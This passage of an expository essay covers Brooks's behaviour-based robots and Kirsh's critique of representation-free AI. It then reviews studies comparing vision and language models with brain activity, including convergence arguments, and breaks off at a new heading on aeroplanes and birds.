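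The same sum can also fail. If the chair is exactly between Allen and the doorway, the push and the pull cancel at a distance of one metre, and in this simplified version the robot stops. Heading in a random direction would soon free it from a chair, but a U-shaped barrier would be much harder to escape, as it was for the ants carrying a large ring.

Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, went round offices collecting empty drink cans. It kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its modules did not send one another messages. The module that found cans drove the robot until a can was in front of the arm, and the arm started moving when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, so Herbert would also carry off a can that a person handed to it. To get back, Herbert followed rules such as turning left after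 going through a door southbound, and it switched to a different set of rules when its fingers were holding something.

Herbert followed rules for the return journey that its programmer had worked out in advance, so part of the competence belonged to the programmer, though an observer might have thought that the robot had a map and a goal. Similarly, part of the slime mould's competence belonged to the people who laid out its food.

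### The argument from evolutionary time

Brooks was confident that this approach would lead to human intelligence, largely because of how long evolution had taken to reach each stage. *Intelligence without representation* dates the first single cells to 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish to 550 million, insects to 450 million, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. If the whole period were a single year, fish would appear in early November, insects in mid-November, humans at about 5:45 p.m. on 31 December, and writing less than a minute before midnight.

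Brooks concluded that moving and sensing must be the hard part, since they took so long to evolve, and that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once a creature can move and sense. He also held that these older abilities are a necessary basis for higher intellect. This is a separate claim, because walking could be harder to build than reasoning without being necessary for it.

The dates are weak evidence that reasoning is simple. Single-celled life takes up most of the ten months before the first fish in the imaginary year. Bacteria swim and sense chemicals, but evolution was also producing photosynthesis and the cell nucleus, which robots don't need. The time an ability took to appear also depends on more than how hard it was to produce. Reasoning may have come late because few animals would have gained enough from it to outweigh the disadvantages of a larger brain.

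A more serious problem is that Brooks started from insects. Human reasoning appeared soon after the brains of apes, which suggests that it is a small step from an ape, but Brooks needed it to be a manageable step from an insect. By his own dates, insects have been able to move and sense for 450 million years, and none has developed human-like reasoning. The last step was probably quick because of something our ancestors acquired between insect-level abilities and the ape brain.

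Culture is another possible explanation for the speed. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested that higher mental skills developed quickly because people could use language to pass on what they learned, which is much faster than passing it on through genes. If he is right, the last few thousand years show how fast knowledge accumulates once a species can talk, but they provide very little evidence about how hard it is to build a creature that can talk.

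### What Kirsh granted

Kirsh's suggestion comes from *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), the most detailed reply to Brooks, published in the same journal volume. Kirsh took Brooks to be claiming that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts and runs on mechanisms we share with insects.

To have a concept in Kirsh's sense, a creature must be able to find something that stays the same across many situations and treat it as a unit that it can combine with others. Someone with the concept *red* understands that both apples and paint can be red, and can consider a red door while looking at a green one. Someone who can judge that the number 5 is prime can also make other judgements about it, such as that it comes after 4. Kirsh thought that chimpanzees certainly have such abilities, that dogs may have elements of them, and that praying mantises certainly don't.

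Having a concept is a stricter standard than having a representation. A vision system may mark the edges in an image, and these marks represent real edges, but the system cannot use them to think about edges in general. Kirsh noted that Brooks's robots are full of signals that vary with things in the world. If such signals count as representations, the robots have representations too.

Kirsh agreed with Brooks that a creature can manage surprisingly well without concepts if its situation contains enough information to settle what to do. His example was a jigsaw puzzle. A player can tell whether a piece fits by looking at it or trying it, and a piece that fits never has to come out, so the player doesn't need to think ahead. The puzzle is visually demanding but intellectually simple. In the same way, a robot might recognise every door in a building from two opposite corners, as long as it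 stays upright and nobody installs a different kind of door.

Making tea for guests, by contrast, depends partly on things that can't be seen from the kettle. Pouring and stirring may work like Allen's layers, but the number of cups depends on how many people are sitting in another room, and how to stack the tray depends on what still has to go on it and how bumpy the walk to the parlour will be.

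### Finding the way back, lifting a cup and choosing a snack

Kirsh argued that some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts and other representations or are much easier with them. For perception, he gave the example of a robot that has no plan and so often goes the wrong way. This does little harm if the robot can go back, but on the way back it sees everything from the other side. It has to recognise from behind a cupboard it has only seen from the front, and a stored picture of the front won't help.

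Many animals avoid this problem by using scent, and *Physarum* does so with its trail of slime. Herbert avoided it with a compass and rules written for its surroundings. But a robot in an unfamiliar house has no such rules, and most householders would not want it to leave a trail. It needs a record of the cupboard that doesn't depend on where the robot was standing. This is a good reason to give it a representation of the cupboard's shape, but not a concept, since Kirsh himself says that models of shape are not yet concepts.

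To show how a lack of concepts limits learning, Kirsh imagined a robot that picks up Coke cans. Its hand responds to a streak of red and a shiny circle, which are quick to detect and work well for these cans. A coffee cup has neither, so nothing the robot has learned about grasping helps it pick up the cup, even though a person would find the two tasks almost the same. The similarity appears only in a more abstract description, such as "a rigid container about as wide as a hand".

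Brooks's summary of learning in his laboratory lends this some support. He distinguished four things a robot might learn: a representation of the world, the settings of its sensors and motors, how its behaviours should interact, and entirely new behaviours. The laboratory's robots had learned all of these except new behaviours. For example, a six-legged robot learned to walk in a minute or two by learning when to use movements its legs could already make. Similarly, the box jellyfish's training adjusted a turn it could already make.

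Kirsh's example for control is a household robot that makes a midnight snack. The simplest design would give the robot a store for each want, and each store would fill up over time. When the robot opened the refrigerator, it would take whatever satisfied the want with the fullest store. This works for hunger and thirst, but a person choosing food also cares about taste, appearance and diet, and no single want always takes priority. Kirsh adds that he would give up an unappetising breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch. A robot that chose by its fullest store would eat the breakfast, because the voucher would not satisfy its immediate want for food.

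The trade-off between taste and diet is less of a problem for Brooks than Kirsh suggests. A designer could give each want a weight and have the robot choose the food with the highest total, which requires arithmetic but no concepts. The voucher is harder to handle without concepts, because its value comes from a lunch that doesn't exist yet, and the robot can't tell from how the voucher looks whether the restaurant is good.

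The claim that concepts make these tasks easier is in some ways stronger than the claim that they are necessary. A designer could in principle list every object with the right way to grasp it, but this would be a bad method, like multiplying in Roman numerals. A grip depends on weight, hardness and smoothness as well as shape, so if there were 1,000 shapes and ten grades of each of the other three, the list would have a million entries.

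### Things that are absent or abstract

In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio coined the term *representation-hungry* for the kind of problem the voucher poses. Such a problem concerns either something absent, such as a future lunch or an accident that didn't happen, or something abstract, such as other people's property, whose instances have no common appearance. A borrowed pen may look identical to one's own and nothing like a borrowed house. A robot cannot respond directly to something that isn't there or see a feature that has no visible mark, so something inside the robot apparently has to stand in for it.

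Clark and Toribio argued that people who reject representations had mostly chosen examples, such as walking and avoiding obstacles, in which the relevant things are present. Success with those examples provides little evidence about cases in which the relevant things are absent. Clark and Toribio did not claim that all behaviour requires representations.

However, the category does not perfectly separate easy problems from hard ones. A tree that sheds its leaves in autumn prepares for winter before it arrives. It needs no idea of winter, because the days are already shortening and winter reliably follows. Kirsh allows that a creature guided by perception can anticipate the future if there is evidence of it in the present. The difficulty comes when the same evidence may be followed by several futures that call for different actions.

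Some philosophers even deny that thinking about absent things requires internal representations. People often replace an absent thing with a present one. A shopper with a list, for example, doesn't have to remember the empty refrigerator. But whoever wrote the list had to know what the words on it stood for. The list reduces how much the shopper needs to represent, but it doesn't explain how people can write lists.

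### Brooks's answers

One of Brooks's answers to this kind of criticism was that critics had misunderstood the ban on representation. His robots could have partial models of the world, as long as no central part of the robot kept and consulted a complete one. Toto, another of the laboratory's robots, built a map of landmarks as it wandered and used it to navigate. Each landmark was represented by a small piece of the control network. When Toto had to go somewhere, a signal spread from the destination through neighbouring landmarks until it reached the robot's current position and indicated which way to go. The signal spread a little like the chemical waves used to find paths through mazes.

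Müller concludes from this that Brooks was rejecting central control, and that his machines contain about as much representation as traditional ones. If he is right, much of the criticism misses Brooks's main point, but the programme is also less radical. Toto's map represents places that are out of sight, so it meets part of Clark and Toribio's demand, though only for places Toto has already visited. Toto still could not handle a voucher for a restaurant it had never seen.

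Brooks also reported that problems which seem to need symbolic reasoning, especially those resembling puzzles, tend not to arise for a robot with a body in a real building. That may have been true of a robot looking for cans, but a robot making tea for guests would meet such problems regularly.

Brooks rejected the obvious compromise of letting simple layers deal with the chair and a conventional reasoning program deal with the guests. He argued that such hybrids only postpone the reasoning program's limits a little. He believed that his approach could "cover the whole story", including human intelligence, and expected thought and consciousness to emerge as robots dealt with more complex surroundings. He added that whether he was right was an empirical question.

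### Is a first step progress?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued for decades that human intelligence does not consist in following rules, so he had some sympathy with Brooks's attack on traditional AI. But he also thought that AI researchers kept committing what the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had called the *first-step fallacy*. They took an early success as evidence that they were on the way to their goal, even though the methods that produced it might never get them there.

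The objection is about evidence, so it does not show that Brooks's approach could not succeed. It applies equally to the traditional programs Brooks disliked, and to anyone who infers from a chess program that general intelligence is near. Answering it requires evidence about the later steps, such as whether each new ability takes about as much work to add as the one before and whether the additions are of the kind the goal requires.

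Brooks's laboratory showed that the approach could handle a more complicated body. Its first six-legged robot had 12 motors and 20 sensors, and the next used the same kind of control with 23 motors and more than 150 sensors. This doesn't show that the approach could handle guests in another room, and Brooks admitted that nobody could yet say whether it would extend to arbitrarily complex systems. He thought the same was true of traditional AI, which seems fair.

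In the 1990s Brooks's group moved from insect-like robots to Cog, a robot with a humanlike head, arms and torso, which was supposed to learn to "think" by building on its bodily experience. Cog learned to look at things and reach for them, but it came nowhere near abstract thought. According to Counterbalance's *Embodied Robotics and Emergent Behaviors*, Brooks predicted in 2002 that by about 2020 people would share the planet with robots that had emotions, desires, love and pride, but few people would say this happened.

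### Vacuum cleaners and text

Insect-like control succeeded in the home. iRobot, which Brooks had helped to found, introduced the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. Early models had no map. They moved in spirals, followed walls and turned away after bumping into things, and given enough time they covered most of the floor. This method suits vacuuming because cleaning one patch never makes another dirtier and a wasted minute does no harm.

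Later robot vacuum cleaners used maps to clean in rows and go to a particular room on request. Müller describes one by Peter Wallis that checked whether a sensor's signal had reached a set limit and used a separate module to build a grid map. Even in the task that best suited Brooks's approach, engineers found some memory of places out of sight useful. However, a floor plan is not a concept in Kirsh's sense, and the success of these machines does not support his claim that any plausible household robot will sometimes need symbols.

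Abstract reasoning came from somewhere else entirely. Large language models learned first to predict text, without moving anything or bumping into anything, and by 2026 systems built on them were solving research problems in mathematics. This counts heavily against the claim that a machine must be able to move and sense before it can reason. The text does come from people with bodies, so the models may have inherited some of what those people learned by moving about. That is cultural transmission of the kind Kirsh described, and it let engineers skip the stage that Brooks thought unavoidable. (Whether the models use anything like concepts internally is a matter for the next section.)

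In *Intelligence without Robots*, a 1993 reply to Brooks, Oren Etzioni argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He proposed that researchers study agents in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper. Many of today's AI agents work in such environments.

Brooks was right, however, that moving and sensing would be hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec also observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to make computers do well at intelligence tests or draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation, which resembled Brooks's, was that evolution has been improving animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, so people find them effortless and fail to notice how much work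 they involve. Abstract thought, he argued, is so recent that people are still bad at it, so a machine can outperform them without being very good.

A less flattering explanation for engineers is that they had far more data on reasoning than on physical skills. People have written down a great deal of what they think, but hardly anything about how hard their fingers press on an egg. A program can also play a million games of draughts overnight, while a robot has to practise handling eggs in real time. The history of image recognition fits this explanation better than Moravec's. Recognising objects by sight is a very old ability, yet machines became good at it years before they could write a competent essay, once researchers had collected millions of labelled photographs. If data is the main obstacle, robots could catch up much faster than the evolutionary timetable suggests.

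Household robots are starting to test this. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had not trained. Its control system, π0.5, first chose the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then produced the movements. That year the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid home robot priced at about $20,000, with deliveries planned for 2026. 1X planned for a person to operate Neo remotely for chores it had not learned.

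These machines look more like the hybrid that Brooks rejected than like an insect-style robot with more layers. They use words to choose the next step, which is also close to what Kirsh expected, though a system that produces the words "pick up the plate" may not have the concept of a plate in his full sense. In 2026 the most common household robot is still a floor cleaner, and a machine that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a snack to its owner's taste is not yet an ordinary product.

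## How far machines that outperform people resemble brains

Few of the organisms and robots described so far do their tasks better than people. Computers clearly outperform people at many tasks, so for them the task claim depends on whether they work as a human brain does. A pocket calculator plainly doesn't, but the most capable AI systems of 2026 are harder to judge because they are artificial neural networks, whose design was partly inspired by the brain, and most of their training material comes from people.

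### Two results in mathematics

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements contain at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 is only about 1.2 for a million points, but it grows without limit as n increases.

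The mathematician Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that everyone in the field had thought about the problem, so the model outdid a great many capable people. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics. Erdős's best arrangement can be understood through the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model's proof replaces these with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries. This step fits Kirsh's account of concepts, because it puts what the number systems have in common to a new use. Judged by its output, at least, the model has something that functions like concepts.

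OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) followed on 8 September. It presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. Mathematicians had been trying to settle whether this can happen for about 90 years. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof. They needed about 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Producing and checking a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, took another 17 hours.

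No group of people could work like that, but the difference is in speed and organisation. It doesn't show whether the processing inside each agent resembles a brain's.

### How to score a resemblance

A system can resemble the brain in its parts, its learning process, its internal representations or its pattern of errors. The parts of these machines are very different from the brain's. Quanta Magazine reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. The machines also learn differently. A language model normally stops adjusting its connections when training ends, while a brain keeps learning. It is less obvious whether their representations and errors resemble the brain's, but researchers can measure both.

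To compare representations, they usually take three steps:

1. They present the same pictures or sentences to a network and to people or monkeys, and record the activity of the network's units and of the brain.
2. Using most of the items, they look for the weighted sum of the units' activity that best predicts the activity at each recorded place in the brain.
3. They use these weights to predict the brain's response to the remaining items, and calculate how closely the predictions correlate with the recordings.

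Suppose five pictures remain for the last step, and the researchers are predicting the activity at one place in the brain. The predictions and the recordings both average 3.

| Picture | Predicted | Recorded | Predicted minus average | Recorded minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
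| E | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The products add up to 6. The squared differences from the average add up to 10 for the predictions and 10 for the recordings. The correlation is 6/√(10 × 10), or 0.6. Predictions that rose and fell exactly in step with the recordings would score 1, and unrelated ones would score about 0 on average.

Brain recordings are noisy and people's brains differ, so even another person's brain would not score 1. Researchers therefore often divide the score by the correlation they get when they predict one person's brain activity from other people's. If that correlation is 0.75, the network's score of 0.6 becomes 0.6/0.75, or 0.8.

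An 80% score shows only that the network contains the right information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, because the researchers chose the weights to make the predictions as good as possible. It doesn't mean that the network works 80% like a brain. Some of the score doesn't depend on learning. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) found that language models with random connections scored about half as well as trained ones, mainly because their design lets them combine information from several words. They also found that the trained models' raw scores fell by half when the test used entirely new topics instead of new sentences about familiar ones.

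Errors are easier to compare. If people often mistake a wolf for a dog but rarely for a sheep, researchers can check whether a network does the same.

### Vision models grow more accurate and less brain-like

In the mid-2010s Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures somewhat like neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. More accurate networks matched the neurons better. If that trend had continued, networks that outperformed people would have been the most brain-like.

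*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares networks' scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with how well they predict the activity of neurons recorded in monkeys. The predictions improved as accuracy rose to about 70%, where the best networks explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' activity. Beyond that point, more accurate networks made worse predictions.

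The researchers then tested hundreds of networks on a second set of monkey recordings. They took human accuracy from an earlier study in which five people labelled most of the ImageNet test pictures. About 30% of the networks were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the monkey neurons no better than a small network from 2019 called MobileNetV3.

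A third comparison suggests what had changed. In an online game, people highlighted the parts of each picture that they thought mattered for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these highlights with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best match explained about half the variation in the human highlights, and it came from a network that was not among the most accurate. More accurate networks relied more on things people considered unimportant, such as background textures and even watermarks. (This may help on ImageNet and fail elsewhere, which matters more for general intelligence.)

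These results support the task claim, because EVA-02 outperformed people at labelling photographs without being more brain-like than much weaker networks. Its extra accuracy therefore didn't come from a closer resemblance to the brain. But the networks still predict a fair amount of the neurons' activity, so the results don't show that a network with no resemblance to the brain could do the task. Networks also don't necessarily become less brain-like as they improve. When the researchers trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people had highlighted, the match with monkey neurons improved.

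### Larger studies, and some that disagree

Linsley and colleagues mostly tested networks that other people had built, which differed in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, and fitted a curve to show how resemblance changes with the amount of computation used in training:

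match in errors = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

match in neural activity = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, in units of ten trillion. Putting three values into the formulas gives these results:

| Operations in training | Match in errors | Match in neural activity |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 10²³ | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The curve for the match between networks' errors and people's keeps rising towards 1, although its upper part is a projection, while the curve for the match in neural activity never passes 0.48. If the curves are right, a network could come to confuse the same objects as people do while its internal activity remained only moderately like a brain's. Similar mistakes would then be weaker evidence than they seem that the network and the brain work in a similar way.

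By contrast, a study from Meta's AI laboratory found that larger versions of DINOv3, a network that learns from unlabelled images, were consistently more brain-like. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of the network and compared them with brain scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. The average correlation with the scans was 0.096 for a version with 21 million adjustable connections and 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion.

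That is a gain of about 11% from a network fifty times as large, which is compatible with a score that is levelling off. The two groups also measured different things. Linsley and colleagues used neurons in one visual region of monkeys, whereas the gains in the Meta study came mostly from regions of the human brain that handle later stages of processing, including parts of the frontal lobe. The Meta team also varied the size of the networks, so its results do not show whether networks that outperform people are the most brain-like.

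A model can also score highly at predicting brain activity and still differ greatly from the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 vision models against scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. On the usual test, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. But activity in each visual region of one person's brain predicts some regions of another person's brain well and others poorly, and this pattern is very similar across pairs of people. The paper therefore added a stricter test, which checks whether models reproduce the pattern. A model of an early visual region, for example, should predict that region well and later regions less well. No model reproduced these patterns as faithfully as human brains did, and some of the top scorers on the usual test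 did particularly badly. They predicted early and late regions about equally well, so they are useful for forecasting brain activity but unlikely to work like any single region.

*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) found that, in some cases, trained networks and networks with random connections predicted activity in the human visual cortex about equally well but captured different aspects of it.

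### Language models and the language network

The human language network is a set of regions, mostly on the left side of the brain, that respond strongly to language but hardly at all to music or arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared it with eight language models from the Pythia family, the largest nearly 500 times the size of the smallest. Each model had learned from the same text, about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers tested 34 saved versions from different stages of training against five sets of brain recordings.

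The models' resemblance to the brain's language network rose sharply and peaked after about 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training, then levelled off or declined. The rise followed the models' growing command of grammar fairly closely. Their general knowledge and everyday reasoning went on improving long after the resemblance peaked. Larger models were not reliably more brain-like when the researchers compared the same number of units from each.

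The study also used the reading times of 180 people. Readers slow down at unexpected words, so the researchers checked whether people took longer over the words that a model had predicted badly. Early in training, models that matched the brain better also matched reading times better. This link faded as the models became better than people at predicting the next word. For example, a model trained on thousands of pages about an obscure river may easily predict the river's name, which would still slow a reader down.

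According to the paper's subtitle, language models "outgrow" the human language network. The reading times fit that description, but the match with brain activity mostly levelled off rather than collapsing. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) also found a plateau. Models with about 3 billion adjustable connections predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 billion did clearly worse. Models seem to gain some resemblance to the brain as they learn a language well, but further gains in ability don't increase it.

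Two other findings suggest that the resemblance is useful. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers retrained the language model BERT so that its internal activity no longer predicted brain activity well. It remained about as good at predicting words but did worse on linguistic tasks than a version retrained to keep the resemblance. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the resemblance themselves. But retraining may also have damaged something else the tasks required, and BERT is far less capable than current models. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), researchers pushed models' internal activity in directions it shared with human brain activity, which raised the models' accuracy on reasoning problems by up to 13 percentage points.

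Neither finding shows that a machine must resemble a brain to outperform people, because a brain-like feature can help a model without being the only way to get the same benefit.

It is also unclear what the scores for language measure. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that researchers have no criterion for telling whether a model and a brain share a mechanism or merely have correlated activity. Neuroscientists know less about how the brain processes language than about how it processes vision, so a shared mechanism for language is harder to describe.

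The language network may be the wrong part of the brain to compare models with when considering their results in mathematics. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that people with brain damage confined to the language areas can lose their language and still reason and do mathematics. How closely a model matches the language network therefore may not show whether it finds proofs the way a mathematician does.

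### Do hard tasks leave only one kind of solution?

The best argument that capable machines will come to resemble brains is that hard problems have few solutions. Rosa Cao, a philosopher, and Daniel Yamins, who had found the early match between networks and monkey neurons, call this the contravariance principle. The harder the task, the smaller the range of networks that can do it, so the more alike any two of them are likely to be.

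Adding requirements to a task can rule out some of the ways of doing it. For example, suppose a rule must turn 2 into 4. Doubling, squaring and adding 2 all work. If the rule must also turn 3 into 9, squaring still works, but doubling and adding 2 don't. "Multiply by 5 and subtract 6" also meets both requirements, but it fails if the rule must also turn 4 into 16.

However, these demands narrow down only what the system computes, which Marr distinguished from the procedure it follows. You can square 4 by multiplying it by itself or by adding the first four odd numbers (1 + 3 + 5 + 7), and you can't tell from a list of correct answers which method was used. To conclude that the procedures must also converge, you need another premise, such as that the system lacks the capacity for a roundabout method.

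Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version with such a premise in *Contravariance Theory*. They consider two artificial networks that perform the same hard task with no spare units. One network matches the other weakly if weighted sums of its units' activity reproduce the activity of the other's units. It matches strongly if individual units correspond one to one. They prove that if two neighbouring layers match weakly, the units in the earlier layer must also match strongly. For example, one common type of unit has an output that stays at zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises. The threshold puts a kink in the unit's response that a weighted sum cannot remove, so if the next layers also match, the kinks must be in the same places. A second theorem shows that a weak match in the final layer spreads back through the earlier ones.

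Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable. Their conclusion goes well beyond the theorems, which concern pairs of artificial networks with the same general structure. Brains have different parts, and the networks that engineers build are rarely as small as possible. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, for instance, reports that removing 10 to 25% of a language model's connections had little effect on how well it predicted brain activity. The argument also requires the two systems to be solving the same problem, but labelling photographs for ImageNet covers only a small part of what a monkey does with its eyes.

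The decline that Linsley and colleagues found does not fit the principle well, since the more accurate networks should have been more similar to brains. Höfling and colleagues suggest an explanation: brains and networks may develop the same general-purpose representations because both have to deal with the regularities of natural images, such as edges and shaded surfaces, but they can then use these representations to build different methods for the task itself. A network improving from a low level would then become more like a brain, but one improving from a high level might not.

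### The "platonic" hypothesis

In a related argument, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that different kinds of AI models are coming to represent things in the same way because all of them are approaching a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms. Huh, Cheung and colleagues found that as vision models and language models get larger, they match more closely in which things they represent as similar, even though one kind learns from pictures and the other from text.

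One way to test whether two models represent things similarly is to compare which items each model places closest together. Suppose a vision model places a picture of a dog closest to pictures of a wolf, a fox and a cat, while a language model places a description of the dog closest to descriptions of a wolf, a cat and a horse. The models share two of the dog's three nearest neighbours. With 1,001 items in all, the average overlap by chance would be only 3 in 1,000.

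Other measures, which compare all the items at once, can give high scores by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. Models with more units per layer look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs of layers and two 40-layer models offer 1,600, so a high score by chance is more likely for the larger models. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer went with their descriptions, and counting only similarity above the level found after shuffling. Most of the apparent convergence on measures that compare all the items at once disappeared. The models still agreed about which items were close neighbours, but not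 about the distances between them.

This may be too pessimistic. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the choice of the best pair of layers can itself remove the effect, so convergence on a larger scale remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports a middle position, that models do agree, but less so as the standard becomes stricter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even between models and the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

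It is also unclear whether agreement between representations has much to do with ability. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models' representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and in the layers that process the input before the models reach a decision. Models with random connections were more similar to one another (0.864 on a common measure) than trained ones were (0.612). The paper infers that much of the similarity comes from shared design. These two scores should be treated with caution. AlKhamissi and colleagues had rejected the same measure for comparing models with brains because it gave similar scores whether a model processed real sentences or random strings of words.

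Models can also converge on one another without converging on the brain, since many have similar designs and learn from much the same text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if models and brains were both approaching one true picture of the world, larger and better models should match brains more closely. It reviews brain-scanning studies and concludes that they support this hypothesis, although the early plateau that AlKhamissi and colleagues found does not fit it easily.

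If the convergence arguments turned out to be right, the most capable machines would have brain-like representations. That would weaken the task claim for the tasks concerned, but it would not support the view that machines must fail because they lack something brains have. If hard tasks force any successful system towards a brain-like solution, ordinary training can supply the missing feature without anyone copying it.

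### Ghosts and animals

Language models may resemble people simply because they learned from what people wrote. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, centred his October 2025 essay *Animals vs Ghosts* on this idea. In a passage that the blogger lnebres reproduces in *speaking with ghosts*, Karpathy describes today's models as ghosts, "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents", and as a different kind of intelligence from animals.

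In *The space of minds*, an essay from the following month, Karpathy attributes the difference to the pressures that shaped each kind of mind. Evolution shaped animals to survive in a dangerous physical world, to reproduce and to deal with one another. Language models learn first to imitate human text, then to earn rewards for solving problems, and companies also select them for pleasing users. He thinks these pressures matter more than differences in material or learning method, and that they also explain why models are so uneven. Evolution favours all-round competence because an animal that fails at any of its tasks may die, while a model faces no such penalty for failing at an unusual task.

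The last point is less convincing, because evolution selects only against failures that an organism meets in its usual surroundings. The slime mould also evolved, yet it could not get out of a long dead end. Still, the pressures on brains and machines are plainly different, which is a reason to expect internal differences that brain scores might miss.

Karpathy calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but adds that their training on human writing makes this less clear-cut. How much less depends on what the writing conveys. A table of sums contains only the answers, which a network could learn to reproduce by any method, while a written proof also contains the steps. A model trained on many proofs may therefore learn part of a human procedure, even though its parts and the way it learns are nothing like a brain's.

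Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the same vision network on ten million images each, using ordinary photographs for one, satellite images for another and microscope images of cells for the third. The choice of images affected how brain-like the networks became, and the highest scores in the study went to networks trained on ordinary photographs. The test was not quite neutral, since the people in the scanner had also been looking at ordinary scenes. Still, the result suggests that a machine can resemble the brain partly because of what people chose to train it on.

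### Does such a system count as independent?

The results in mathematics depended on human work. People posed both problems. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture uses tools that number theorists already knew well, though their connection to distances between points was a surprise. The Navier–Stokes result is more contentious. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa found a promising way to attack such equations. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used it, with help from Anthropic's language models, to show that a simpler set of equations for fluids without friction can blow up. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the Navier–Stokes problem after learning about their method, which OpenAI denies.

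These systems rely on earlier work, but so do human mathematicians, who learn from books and adopt one another's methods. This reliance doesn't make the systems brain-like, just as a pocket calculator doesn't work like a brain even though people invented its methods. The task claim is about how a system works, so the source of its knowledge matters only if the system also acquired a human way of working from it.

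Language models are poor evidence that intelligence can arise without brains, because they learn from human writing. Humans once developed mathematics with no books to learn from, and no language model has had to do the same. Language models prove that a machine can absorb and extend what brains have produced, but not that a machine could have started without brains.

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. It defeated one of the strongest chess programs of the time, which was already far better than any person. People had invented chess and designed AlphaZero, but its skill did not come from imitating human players. Its success was limited to chess and two other board games, in which a program can play millions of practice games and the result is always clear. The systems that can do the widest range of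 things learned from human writing, so they are also the least independent of human brains.

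## Whether the brain has to be copied: aeroplanes, birds and efficiency

Although the most capable AI systems learned from human writing, the engineers who built them copied very little of the brain. People who think engineers will never need to copy much more usually point to flight. A Boeing 747 has no feathers and doesn't flap its wings, but it cruises at about 900 kilometres an hour and can weigh about 400 tonnes at take-off. The fastest birds in level flight reach a little over 100 kilometres an hour, and the heaviest flying birds weigh about 20 kilograms.

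Aeroplanes show that engineers can beat an evolved design at some things without copying it, but intelligence may not be like flight.

### What the brain's complexity is evidence of

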